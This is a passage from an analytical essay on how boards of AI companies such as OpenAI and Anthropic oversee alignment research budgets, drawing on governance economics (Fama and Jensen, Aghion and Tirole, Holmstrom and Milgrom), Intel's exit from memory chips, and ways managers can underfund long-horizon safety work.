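Nonprofit directors owe their duty to their organisation's mission and have no investors' returns to weigh against it. Ebrahim, a professor of management who studies nonprofit accountability, writes that the board is responsible for upholding the mission and that a charity's board members cannot take a share of its earnings. Since a nonprofit has no owners and the people it serves usually cannot sue, the state attorney general enforces the directors' duties on behalf of the public.

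This standard is stricter than the one for a public benefit corporation. If a nonprofit ran the AI company in the example, its directors could not defend the $200 million cut by saying investors deserved a better return. They could still argue that the new product would pay for more research in future, and courts usually defer to nonprofit directors' honest judgments too. A nonprofit board can also delegate as freely as a company's board, because section 141 applies to Delaware nonprofits unless their charters provide otherwise.

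An attorney general needs no minimum shareholding and can investigate without a shareholder complaint. But these offices oversee many charities, and they are more likely to act when someone takes charitable money for private use, or when a charity hands its business to investors, than when managers pick one research project over another. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions for OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, but that restructuring was a rare event for the company.

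Ebrahim doubts that OpenAI's two boards will be accountable for safety at all. The nonprofit's tax filing for 2022 gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", while its filing for 2024 gave it as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". He argues that it will be hard to hold directors to a commitment the mission no longer mentions. An attorney general could reply that safety is still part of the mission, because a dangerous system does not benefit all of humanity. The change matters less for research allocation than he suggests, since even the old wording did not specify how much compute safe development required.

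### Would stronger duties help?

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) are sceptical of the structures devised by OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which they call "conflict-laden". They ask whether companies that write public goals into unusual structures neglect ordinary good governance. They propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. Morley and colleagues, who helped to design Anthropic's trust, see more promise in it and describe it as a modest experiment with built-in amendment procedures.

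A legally required committee would address the weakness that the Blue Bell case exposed, because some directors would be explicitly responsible for safety and managers would have someone to report to. But OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's board already have safety committees, so the amendment would change little for research at either company unless it also specified what managers had to tell the committee, including which alignment projects they had turned down for lack of compute.

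There is also a case for leaving the duties weak. *Where Is the Care in Caremark* (2025) starts from the problem that any organisation must give experts power and resources to achieve its goals, and then control how they use them. Judges know less about alignment research than the managers whose choices they would review. If shareholders could sue over a research portfolio, directors might favour projects with results they could show in court over a five-year study that may find nothing. Judicial deference protects a board that funds such a study, as well as managers who cut it.

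## Why does formal authority over budgets so often lack effect?

A board with the legal power to set a research budget may still have little influence on which experiments run. Directors choose among the options that managers present, and they rarely know enough to tell whether a better one is missing. Economists studied this problem decades before anyone raised it about AI companies, because shareholders and university trustees have it too.

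### Proposing and approving

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split every decision into four steps. Someone proposes a use of resources (initiation), someone approves it (ratification), someone carries it out (implementation), and someone measures the results and rewards people accordingly (monitoring). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control".

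Suppose an alignment team wants 2,000 chips for three months. The team lead initiates the decision by asking for them. The head of research ratifies the request by ranking it high enough to get chips, or turns it down. If it is ratified, engineers set the quota and the team runs its experiments. To monitor the decision, someone would later check whether the chips arrived, what the team found, and whether the head of research had ranked the project sensibly. The board has no part in the first three steps, and it can take part in the fourth only if somebody has kept a record.

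The board ratifies large decisions, such as a budget for the whole company. By the time the chief executive proposes a budget, managers have turned down many requests that the proposal doesn't list. For example, the heads of research might consider giving alignment work 2, 6 or 10 per cent of research compute, and the chief executive might put forward the plan with 2 per cent. Directors who would have chosen 10 per cent would never see that plan. They could reject the budget, but that would hold up everything else in it, including the chips meant for alignment researchers.

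Fama and Jensen defend this division of labour. In a complex organisation, people at many levels hold detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on, so it makes sense for them to propose decisions and carry them out. Other people should approve and monitor those decisions, so that nobody is solely responsible for both making and checking them. The same separation applies at every level. A head of research ratifies what team leads propose, and the chief executive ratifies what the head of research proposes. Most approvals therefore happen well below the board, as Fama and Jensen recommend.

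The theory also describes how a board can learn what its chief executive leaves out. Colleagues learn a great deal about each other's work, and Fama and Jensen expect a good board to use that knowledge by including several senior managers, asking more junior ones how their superiors are doing, and protecting managers who sit on the board from reprisals. Ilya Sutskever was such a director at OpenAI in 2023, when he also helped to lead the Superalignment team. Part-time directors who hear only from the chief executive lack the information from other managers that the theory treats as essential.

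Applying the theory to a mission raises a bigger difficulty. Fama and Jensen argue that some kinds of organisation survive because they supply what customers want at the lowest price while covering their costs. Their concern is that managers will enrich themselves at the expense of shareholders or donors. Long-horizon alignment research would mostly benefit people who are neither, so a company could meet their standard for separating management from control and still do very little of this research. Share prices and the threat of a takeover help to discipline managers in ordinary listed companies, but they wouldn't correct this, since both respond to expected profits.

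Private universities are a closer comparison. Their trustees are mostly donors, not research experts. According to Fama and Jensen, the trustees rely on reports from faculty senates and appointments committees, and on reviews by scholars elsewhere. Deans and presidents usually serve fixed terms, each followed by a formal evaluation. Trustees therefore don't depend on the president for all their information. An AI company would find outside review harder to arrange, because much of its research is secret and the best-qualified reviewers may work for competitors.

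### What the final say is worth

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model of this problem. Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, which depends on who has the information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but will usually avoid doing so if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same thing. One of the paper's examples is a board and its managers.

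In their model, a board and a manager can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first the projects all look alike, and some are bad enough that picking one blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Both sides investigate. If the board finds out what the projects are worth, it picks its favourite. If only the manager finds out, he proposes his own favourite and the board approves it, because the alternative is to do nothing. If neither learns anything, nothing happens. When the board has formal authority, its expected payoff is

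U = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where

- B is the value to the board of its favourite project, which for a mission-minded board would be how much the project advances the mission;
- E is the probability that the board learns what the projects are worth;
- e is the probability that the manager learns this;
- α is the congruence between them, meaning the fraction of B that the board can expect when the manager gets his favourite project;
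- g(E) is what it costs the board, in time and effort, to become informed.

The first term covers the cases where the board decides for itself, and the second covers those where it approves the manager's proposal.

If B = 1, E = 0.05, e = 0.8 and α = 0.4, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.304, so the board's payoff is 0.354 before the cost of becoming informed. About 86 per cent of that payoff comes from proposals the board approved without understanding them. The four input values are invented, but a low E is realistic for part-time directors. With a list of 300 projects like OpenAI's, an E of 0.05 would mean that the board understood 15 of them.

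If the board doubles E to 0.10, its payoff rises to 0.388. If it leaves E unchanged and finds a manager with an α of 0.8, its payoff rises to 0.658. To match that through monitoring alone, it would have to understand about half of all the choices. On these numbers, choosing managers who share the mission raises the board's payoff far more than monitoring them more closely.

This conclusion depends on how much congruence and monitoring can each change. An extra percentage point of monitoring adds almost as much to the payoff as an extra point of congruence (0.0068 versus 0.0076). Congruence has the larger effect in the example because it rises by 40 points, while monitoring rises by only five. Those increases seem realistic for directors who meet a few times a year, but less so for a board with its own technical staff.

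A board also has to recognise congruence. In the model α is known from the start, but every candidate to run an AI company will claim to care about safety. The directors may need to look closely at a candidate's past decisions to tell an α of 0.4 from one of 0.8, which takes some of the same knowledge as monitoring. Aghion and Tirole do not address this problem, though they mention that a superior could raise congruence through recruitment, training, career paths and rules that limit what subordinates may choose.

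The same model shows how little formal authority may be worth. If the board gave the manager an irrevocable right to choose, the board would get its preferred option only when it was informed and he wasn't. Its payoff would be eαB + (1 − e)EB, again before costs. The table compares the two arrangements, assuming both sides investigate as hard as before.

| | Board has the final say | Manager has the final say | Difference |
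|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.05, α = 0.4 | 0.354 | 0.330 | 0.024 |
| E = 0.10, α = 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.340 | 0.048 |
| E = 0.05, α = 0.8 | 0.658 | 0.650 | 0.008 |

Formal authority always adds Ee(1 − α)B to the board's payoff, because it matters only when both sides know what the projects are worth and disagree about which to choose. This is rare when E is 0.05, so a legal device that only secured the final say for a mission-minded board would improve the board's payoff by just 0.024. The device would be worth more if it also led to better-informed directors or better-chosen managers.

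The model understates the board's authority in one important case. Aghion and Tirole assume that the manager's favourite project never harms the board, and they note in a footnote that this assumption matters. If one project would do real damage and the manager can prove which one it is, an uninformed board can refuse everything until he proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. A release review can work like this. Members of OpenAI's SSC don't need to understand an AI model as well as its makers do, because they can withhold approval until they see convincing test results. The same tactic is much less effective for long-horizon research, because nobody can produce such proof for a study that may or may not pay off in six years.

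### When monitoring backfires

The example so far has treated the manager's effort as fixed, but in the full model he chooses how hard to investigate, and he has less reason to do so if he expects the board to overrule him. His effort satisfies (1 − E)b = g′(e), where b is what he personally gains from his favourite project and g′(e) is the cost to him of a little more effort. As E rises, the left side falls and so does his effort.

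Suppose his effort falls in proportion to his chance of being left alone. When the board doubles E from 0.05 to 0.10, e drops from 0.8 to about 0.76. The payoff is then 0.373 instead of the 0.388 it would be if e stayed at 0.8, so the board loses nearly half of the gain from closer monitoring. If e fell to 0.7, the payoff would be 0.352, and the board would be slightly worse off than before, even without counting its directors' time.

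In an AI company, the initiative that matters comes from the researchers who think of the experiments. A team lead who expected directors to rearrange her projects every quarter might stop putting months of thought into a plan. Long-horizon work would probably suffer more than most, since it needs more of that thought before it produces results.

But only some kinds of monitoring have this effect. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes. In those cases, closer checks make people behave better. Checking whether a team received the number of chips the company promised is monitoring of this second kind, and the researchers would presumably welcome it. Directors risk discouraging initiative when they start choosing the experiments.

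The model can also explain why boards neglect some areas entirely. When one superior has many subordinates, each gets less attention, and Aghion and Tirole find that an organisation does best when its superiors are somewhat overloaded, because subordinates can then trust them not to interfere. They also describe an outcome where the superior gives all her attention to a few subordinates and none to the rest. A board could easily end up watching launches and security incidents while ignoring basic research. In a version of the model where investigating a product delays it, the superior checks a product less before approving it if it will become obsolete sooner. AI models become obsolete quickly, so a board is likely to rush its approval of chips to finish one. An alignment study is less urgent, so the board could take time to review it more carefully, but often the study will just be delayed.

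Aghion and Tirole's theory offers reasons both for and against a board delegating long-horizon research. They expect superiors to keep decisions for which they can't trust their subordinates' preferences. They note that companies have traditionally made long-term investments centrally because a division manager may ignore the effects on other divisions and on their successors. This fits alignment research with distant benefits rather well. But they also expect superiors to delegate unfamiliar and innovative work, where superiors know little and depend on the initiative of others, and alignment research fits that description too. One answer is for the board to decide the total resources for this research and let researchers choose the experiments.

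The model has only two levels, but an AI company has several between its directors and its experiments. If a chief executive, a head of research and a team lead each had an α of 0.8 towards the person above, and the losses multiplied, the board would have an α of about 0.51 towards the team lead. Aghion and Tirole leave longer hierarchies to future research, so this is only a guess at how quickly shared values might weaken from level to level. They could also strengthen lower down, since an alignment team lead may care more about the mission than anyone above her.

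### What a chief executive tells a strict board

Managers can also affect how much the board knows. Aghion and Tirole show that a manager will make the board's investigation easier only if he expects to gain more from an informed board than from getting his own way. If he has an 80 per cent chance of learning the projects' payoffs himself, he is better off keeping quiet unless the board's favourite project is worth more than 80 per cent as much to him as his own.

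Adams and Ferreira (2005; journal version 2007) model this problem in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. In their model, a board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. He often knows something about the company's options that the directors don't, and decides whether to tell them. The directors then gather some information of their own and choose how intensively to monitor. If their monitoring succeeds, they impose the project they prefer; otherwise he chooses, and they can only give advice.

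A chief executive wants good advice, and directors advise better when they know more. But what he tells them also makes it easier for them to take over the decision. He dislikes that partly because he wants different projects and partly because he values control. A more independent board monitors him more closely, so beyond a certain degree of independence he stops telling it what he knows. Shareholders may then be better off with a friendlier board, which would monitor less and learn more.

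If trustees appoint strict directors, the chief executive may tell the board less. Suppose trustees replaced two directors with people who wanted to triple spending on alignment research. The chief executive might have told the old board that the alignment team was short of chips and asked what it thought. With the new directors there, he might describe the research programme only in general terms. Adams and Ferreira consider whether a board could punish a chief executive for withholding information. They doubt that it would work, because directors who spend little time in the company may not know what they should have been told.

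The effect should be weaker where the chief executive has no choice about what to disclose. Managers have to bring a model that needs the SSC's approval to the committee, however strict its members are. The effect should also be weaker when directors can give useful advice. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano know enough about AI research that OpenAI's managers might consult them despite some risk of interference. A director whose experience is in selling medicines has less to offer on how to study a model's hidden goals, so the chief executive loses little by leaving him out of that discussion.

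Natasha McCauley's testimony that OpenAI's directors doubted what Sam Altman was telling them fits the theory but can't confirm it. She didn't claim he withheld information because the board was strict, and a chief executive may be less than candid with a friendly board too. The model also concerns a single choice of project by the chief executive, whereas team leads are the first to see chip shortages and may have good reason to want the directors to hear about them.

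Adams and Ferreira think that separate bodies for advice and monitoring could ease the conflict. Some European countries have a supervisory board alongside a management board, and an audit committee does something similar within a single board. With the roles separated, the chief executive could speak freely to his advisers, but only if they did not pass on what they heard. A safety committee seems unlikely to agree that its colleagues should keep news of neglected research from it.

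### How Intel left the memory business

For his 1970 book *Managing the Resource Allocation Process*, Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School followed investment projects inside a large corporation with many divisions. People close to the factories and customers defined the projects, and middle managers decided which ones to support, knowing that backing failures would hurt their own reputations. Top executives seldom rejected a project that middle managers had backed. They had more influence through how they organised the company and measured and rewarded its managers, which shaped what the managers were willing to support. In a 2002 article that Adams and Ferreira quote, Bower also argued that boards hesitate to intervene because a formal vote to overrule a chief executive is "tantamount to firing the CEO".

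Christensen and Donovan (2008) use "emergent strategy" to mean the result of many small choices that middle managers, engineers, salespeople and financial staff make each day about what to do first. The people making these choices usually regard them as merely tactical. Their example is Intel, whose move into microprocessors began with an order from Busicom, a minor Japanese calculator company.

Intel's main business at the time was memory chips. It had been the first company to succeed with dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the standard kind of computer memory, and it thought of itself as "the DRAM company", according to Burgelman (1991), in *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's*. Robert Burgelman, a Stanford business school professor, spent years studying how the company changed. *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation* distinguishes projects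 that a company's official strategy calls for from projects that start outside it, and treats the two kinds as competitors for the same resources.

At Intel, products competed for factory space. Innovation Zen's 2006 blog post *Strategy and Resource Allocation* says that production managers met each month to divide capacity among products by expected sales and gross margin (price minus production cost). Japanese companies were making DRAM with fewer defects and at lower cost, while microprocessors were profitable and growing, so this rule would keep moving capacity away from memory. *Fading Memories*, Burgelman's study of Intel's exit from DRAM, confirms the general pattern. Middle managers' actions diverged from official strategy, and internal competition shifted scarce manufacturing resources towards newer and more attractive products.

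Top management was much slower to change. At the end of 1984, Intel's leaders were still considering whether to leave the DRAM business, as Burgelman recounts in *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005). They decided to leave in 1985. According to Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, Intel laid off workers and closed plants as it struggled against Japanese producers, and the success of microprocessors made the decision easier. Middle managers had been moving factory space to newer products before their superiors gave up on memory. If a rule takes away 3 per cent of a product's remaining capacity each month, the product loses half its capacity in under two years, without anyone appearing to decide at any single meeting to abandon it.

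Intel's history suggests that a board can endorse one strategy while a routine rule for allocating resources produces another. OpenAI's heads of research reorder their list of priorities every one to two months, almost as often as Intel's production managers met. An AI company that allocated its chips by gross margin would give nothing to long-horizon alignment research, which has no sales.

But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to use such a rule for research. Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki rank projects by judgment, and Anthropic's managers raised the share of compute going to training, research and internal use even as serving customers became more lucrative. As at Intel, though, the criterion people apply every month may matter more than the strategy the board has approved. If managers rank projects by how much they would improve the next model, alignment research will gradually lose chips,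 much as DRAM lost factory space.

Intel's managers were also right, at least commercially. They moved capacity to a better business while their superiors were still attached to the old one, and shareholders gained. Decisions from below could also help alignment research. Researchers who worry about a model's hidden goals may find chips to study them through the backroom deals that Chen described, even if no director has asked for the work. They may also be the first to notice danger. Burgelman and Andrew Grove, Intel's president when it left the memory business, wrote that early warnings usually come from middle managers or the sales force (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1996). The first hints that Intel should give up DRAM came from managers who returned from Japan feeling that people there had treated them with derision.

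Those managers had customers and competitors to learn from, and Intel's layoffs and plant closures made the problem hard to ignore. A company that does too little alignment research gets no such warning. It could neglect the work for five years while its sales grew, and researchers who objected would have only their own judgment to cite in response to the sales figures.

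## How can managers underfund long-horizon work without breaking a rule?

A company can protect a research team with a chip quota, an approved number of posts or a line in the budget. Managers can respect all of these and still leave the team with much less than the board thinks it has. This can happen unintentionally, through changes that would probably be left out of a board report. For example, a product team borrows some chips because its launch is late, two senior researchers spend a month helping another team, and a vacancy stays open because hiring is slow.

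### Less computing time than the quota

When two jobs need the same chips, the scheduler runs the one with the higher priority. An alignment team with a generous quota can therefore still lose its chips whenever a higher-priority launch needs them.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for research and gives its long-horizon alignment team a quota of 10 per cent. A launch takes the team's chips for 6 weeks of a 13-week quarter, so the team can use them for only 7. Suppose the interruptions also waste a fifth of the team's remaining computing time, because each one destroys the progress a long training run has made since its last save, and engineers need time to restart the run.

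| | Chip-hours in the quarter | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | 21.8 million | 10 per cent |
| After 6 weeks without access | 11.8 million | 5.4 per cent |
| After restarts | 9.4 million | 4.3 per cent |

The board still sees the correct quota, 10 per cent. A director who asked for the scheduler's logs would find 5.4 per cent, a figure that counts wasted hours as used. She would have to ask the team to learn about the restarts.

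A team can also receive too few chips to finish an experiment. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), which draws on accounts from ten current and former employees. People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on large language models were often refused compute or given too little to validate their work. The complaints were about areas such as video and image generation, but an alignment team could have the same problem. If it needs 2,000 chips to test a method on a large model and gets 500, a board report would list the project as funded, but the team may only be able to repeat the test on a smaller model, which wouldn't show whether the method works on a large one.

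Giving the team older chips has a similar effect if the company counts chips rather than the work they do. Suppose the alignment team's 10 per cent consists entirely of an older type that works half as fast as everyone else's. The team then has about 5.3 per cent of the company's research capacity, or about 2.3 per cent once the lost weeks and restarts are included. Managers can have a good reason for this, because the newest chips are most useful for the largest runs and many small experiments work well on old ones. But a team that studies the company's most advanced models may need the newest chips too.

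### Fewer people than the head count

Directors can easily miss unfilled posts because a budget usually covers approved posts, so a team with 20 approved posts and 15 people appears as a team of 20. If the report also gives the number of people, directors will see the gap, but they won't know whether the company is struggling to find good candidates or has stopped looking.

A vacancy at the top can matter more. In July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would do his job until the company found a permanent replacement. An interim head at any company may hesitate to argue for chips against the people who will decide whether she keeps the job.

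Managers can also lend senior researchers to a launch. If the three people who know how to run a team's largest experiments spend ten weeks on the launch, the team's head count stays the same but its main project may stop. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI after Sam Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT* reports that the company moved both staff and computing power from experimental programmes to the chatbot. Altman also told teams to pause commercial side projects, including advertising experiments and shopping agents, so the cuts weren't limited to research. The article relies on the same ten employees as The Irish Times and doesn't independently confirm their account.

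Merging teams makes it harder to compare one year with the next. Mark Chen told OpenAI's staff in July 2026 that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Suppose a company merges 30 safety researchers with 70 others, and a year later the group has 110 people, 20 of whom work on safety. A board report that gives only the group's total would show 10 per cent growth, although a third of the safety posts have gone.

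A merger need not involve any such cut, and outsiders may disagree about whether a team still exists. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for particular risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin objected that no single team now had an overview of the risks. OpenAI could answer that Jain had one. To find out whether the work had shrunk, a director would need to compare the hours and chips devoted to it before and after the change. Even then she would learn little about long-horizon research,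 because much of the team's work was assessing models that OpenAI was about to release.

### More work under the same label

A company can cut long-horizon alignment research and still report higher alignment spending by changing what it counts. Suppose it spends $100 million on this research one year and $70 million the next. In the second year, it also starts to count as alignment $60 million of product reliability work, such as making a chatbot follow instructions more consistently. The board report shows alignment spending rising from $100 million to $130 million. This label may be defensible, since a model that ignores instructions is not doing what people intend.

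Managers can cut one kind of work within a broad category without changing a label or making the cut visible. Chen rejected the employees' account of OpenAI and told reporters that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". He may well be right, since Epoch AI's estimates also suggest a large exploratory programme. But Chen was asked about long-term research in general, and he linked it to OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher. A director who heard only his answer could not tell whether alignment received a quarter of that compute or a hundredth.

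### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Managers have more reason to do these things if their own success depends on launches. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of the problem. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, but opponents expect them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests don't measure.

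In the model, an employee divides her attention between two tasks and finds effort equally burdensome on either. Her employer can measure only one of them. She receives a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. If α is above zero and she gains nothing from the other task, she will give all her attention to the measured one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so an employee would still do some work without a bonus. She would also be willing to divide her time as her employer wished. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer therefore does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

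Most cases are less extreme, because people do some unmeasured work even when they have a bonus for something else. If the employer can measure the first task accurately, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

α = B₁ − sB₂

where

- B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work;
- B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work;
- s is the amount of unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work.

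Suppose that a unit of measured work is worth 10 (B₁), a unit of unmeasured work is worth 8 (B₂), and each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work (s = 0.5). The best bonus is 6, because each unit of measured work adds 10 but displaces unmeasured work worth 4. If B₂ were 30, the best bonus would be −5, so the company would do better to penalise measured work than to reward it. A board that cares about the mission might put the value of alignment research at 30 while its chief executive puts it at 8. They would then disagree about whether to reward launches at all, even if they agreed on everything else.

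At an AI company, the measured tasks are raising revenue and improving benchmark scores. Managers can see sales every day and can test a new model on standard problems within hours of finishing it. Nobody can say with similar confidence whether this quarter's study of a model's hidden goals has made a disaster in 2032 less likely. A head of research with a target of beating a competitor's coding score by June will favour projects that help with it. Even if no money is at stake, falling behind could damage her reputation, since growing AI companies "want to have the best model every quarter", according to someone quoted by The Irish Times.

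A company could try to measure alignment research too, for example by counting papers. But then the same problem would arise within the alignment team, because its members would take less risk by writing three short papers than by doing one five-year study.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing jobs so that one person has the tasks that are easy to measure and another has the tasks that are hard to measure. The employer can then reward the first person strongly without distracting the second. OpenAI's merger seems to do the opposite, since Glaese is responsible for both research and safety. Separating the jobs would not solve the whole problem, because the two groups would still need the same chips. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that restrictions can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure. A rule that launches may not use the alignment team's chips would be such a restriction.

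Giving employees shares is another common way to make them think further ahead. In fast food, for comparison, franchise owners pay a chain such as McDonald's at most 10 per cent of their sales and keep the rest, while managers of restaurants that the chain owns usually get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a franchise owner also benefits from the restaurant's long-term value, so she has a reason to look after it, while a hired manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. Shares could similarly encourage an AI researcher to work on a product that will pay off in five years. But they give much less incentive to do alignment research whose benefits go mainly to the public and will never appear in the share price.

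The model probably exaggerates the danger for people who chose their jobs because they worry about AI. The employee in the model has no preference between the tasks until someone offers a bonus. An alignment researcher may turn down a large bonus to continue her work, but she doesn't usually decide how many chips she gets.

### Short-term pressure at other companies

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked finance executives what they would sacrifice to meet a short-term target. They emailed a survey to 3,174 members of a professional organisation, handed out a paper version at a conference in New York, and interviewed some executives in person. They received answers from 401 companies, a response rate of about 10 per cent.

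In one question, the executives had to imagine that their company was about to miss its quarterly earnings target. In another, they could invest in a project that would return 16 per cent when capital cost the company 12 per cent. The project was clearly worthwhile, but it would reduce the current quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share.

| | Whole sample | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Would cut discretionary spending such as R&D, advertising or maintenance | 79.9% | 90.0% |
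| Would delay a new project at a small sacrifice in value | 55.3% | 71.8% |
| Would change accounting assumptions | 7.9% | 12.8% |
| Average chance of taking the project if earnings still met analysts' forecast | 80% | 74% |
| Average chance of taking it if earnings then missed the forecast | 59% | 51% |

The executives were far more willing to cut real spending than to adjust the accounts. One explained that auditors can question a company's accounting but can't easily challenge ordinary business decisions. A manager's decision to move chips from research to a launch is hard to challenge for the same reason.

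These answers record what respondents said they would do, and nine in ten of those approached did not reply. The question also combined R&D with advertising and maintenance, so an executive who would cut only advertising could agree. Many respondents defended their choices, arguing that missing a target can cause so much market turmoil that a small loss of long-term value is the lesser evil.

The 46 responses from private companies don't support blaming the stock market. In this group, 86 per cent would cut discretionary spending, slightly more than in the rest of the sample, although the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI was also unlisted when Altman declared his code red under pressure from a competitor with a better model.

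*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) provides better evidence on the effect of listing itself. Companies that go public differ from those that stay private, so Bernstein compared companies that completed a listing with companies that applied and then withdrew. Many withdrew because the NASDAQ, a stock index dominated by technology companies, fell after they applied. Such a fall has little to do with the quality of a particular company's research, so he could use it to isolate the effect of listing.

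Bernstein's study covered nearly 2,000 technology companies that applied to list between 1985 and 2003, and almost 40,000 patents, according to Andrews's (2013) summary for Stanford's business school. Bernstein judged a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it. In the five years after listing, average quality fell by about 40 per cent, while companies that stayed private continued much as before. Inventors were about 18 per cent more likely to leave a company that had listed, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48 per cent.

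Listed companies also kept innovating by hiring new inventors and buying more technology from outside. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) describes a separate study in the Journal of Marketing Research, which found that companies introduce more innovations after they list, but that these are less groundbreaking. An annual report that counted new products would show an improvement.

Bernstein found that patent quality fell more at companies where different people served as chief executive and chair of the board. He took this as a sign that pressure from outside investors was part of the cause, since a chief executive who also chairs the board can resist it more easily. A more independent board may therefore harm long-term research if its directors mainly represent shareholders. Directors chosen by a nonprofit or a trust might use the same independence to protect research.

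Patents are a poor guide to alignment research, which may produce nothing a company could patent or sell. If anything, this makes the results more worrying, because companies became less ambitious even in research that might have made them money.

### The case for the managers

Managers who move resources away from long-horizon alignment research may be making the right decision, even by the standards of a board that cares only about the mission. Commercial safety work can produce knowledge that is still useful years later. A company that wants its agents to follow instructions for ten hours unsupervised has to learn when and why they ignore them, and researchers who study more capable systems will need the same knowledge. Chen made the related argument that releasing products strengthens OpenAI's research by giving it faster feedback.

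Andrea Vallone's job at OpenAI is another example. According to The Hans India, she had to protect the mental health of people who became emotionally attached to ChatGPT, a mission that two people familiar with her departure called "impossible." This was an urgent product problem, but it also raised the question of how an AI system should treat someone whose wishes conflict with their interests, which will matter more as people rely on these systems for bigger decisions.

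In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, this argument means that s can be negative. If work on a launch makes long-term alignment work easier, people will do more of both, and the company should reward launches more generously. With s at −0.5 and the earlier values of 10 and 8, the best bonus rises from 6 to 14. The argument is stronger for staff than for chips, because a researcher may learn something from a launch that helps her later, but a chip that is serving customers can't run her experiment at the same time.

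Some long-horizon projects should also lose resources. A team may have built its plan around a kind of model that the company no longer uses, or spent three years on a method that keeps failing on larger models. The people who know the project best may be slow to admit that it should be cut. If managers could never cut alignment projects, weak ones would keep chips that better ones needed, and new researchers with better ideas would have to wait.

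A falling share of compute also does not always mean less research. Epoch AI's estimates put OpenAI's R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. If alignment's share had fallen from a hypothetical 4 per cent to 3 per cent, its spending would still have risen from $200 million to $270 million. Whether the extra money buys more research depends on what the team studies. If an experiment on the newest model costs twice as much as the same experiment on the previous one, 35 per cent more money pays for fewer experiments.

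### Telling neglect from prioritisation

A drop in spending doesn't show whether a manager evaluated a project and found it weak or never considered it. Graham and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary companies, which may cut R&D only because they have fewer good opportunities to invest in.

The timing of the cuts would be more revealing. If an alignment team loses chips mostly in the weeks before launches and never gets the time back, the launches are probably the cause. If it loses them after a disappointing pilot study, a manager may have made a sensible judgment about the research. The scheduler's logs would show when the chips were reassigned and which projects received them. A transfer from one alignment project to a more promising one is hard to call neglect, even if it ends the first team's work.

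Managers' reasons are also useful evidence if they were written down at the time. A board could compare how managers treated alignment proposals with how they treated equally speculative proposals for improving models, such as OpenAI's bet on reasoning models, with which the company was patient. If alignment projects of similar size and uncertainty had to produce results in six months, managers would be applying a stricter standard to them, whatever they said about the mission. If both kinds of project were given the same amount of time and managers still turned down the alignment work, they would have a much stronger case for their decision.

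Undersized grants are harder to defend. A manager who thinks a study is promising should give it enough chips to reach an answer, and otherwise should refuse it. A small grant makes sense for a pilot, but only if everyone has agreed what result would earn the team more. Without that agreement, the manager avoids an argument with the researchers but uses the company's chips on an experiment that can't succeed.

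The departure of Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, shows how hard it can be to judge a case from outside. Tworek had led work on reasoning and wanted to study continual learning, in which a model learns new information without forgetting what it learned before. According to The Hans India, people close to him said that OpenAI repeatedly refused his requests for more compute. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought the existing approach to language models was more promising, and Tworek left in January 2026 after a standoff between them.

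Pachocki had a scientific reason, and he may have been right. But a research head under pressure to improve ChatGPT may also find it easier to believe that the research most useful to ChatGPT is the most promising. A record showing that he reached this view before the code red and applied it to other projects would be good evidence of prioritisation. If the refusals began only when a competitor pulled ahead, Tworek would have a better case.

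## What happened to OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its compute?

Outsiders can't check whether Tworek's project got the compute it deserved, because OpenAI never said how much it should get. OpenAI did name an amount for alignment research in July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team and publicly promised a fifth of its compute to the problem the team would study. By the end of May 2024, both of the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI had closed the team, and people familiar with its work were saying that it had never received most of the promised compute.

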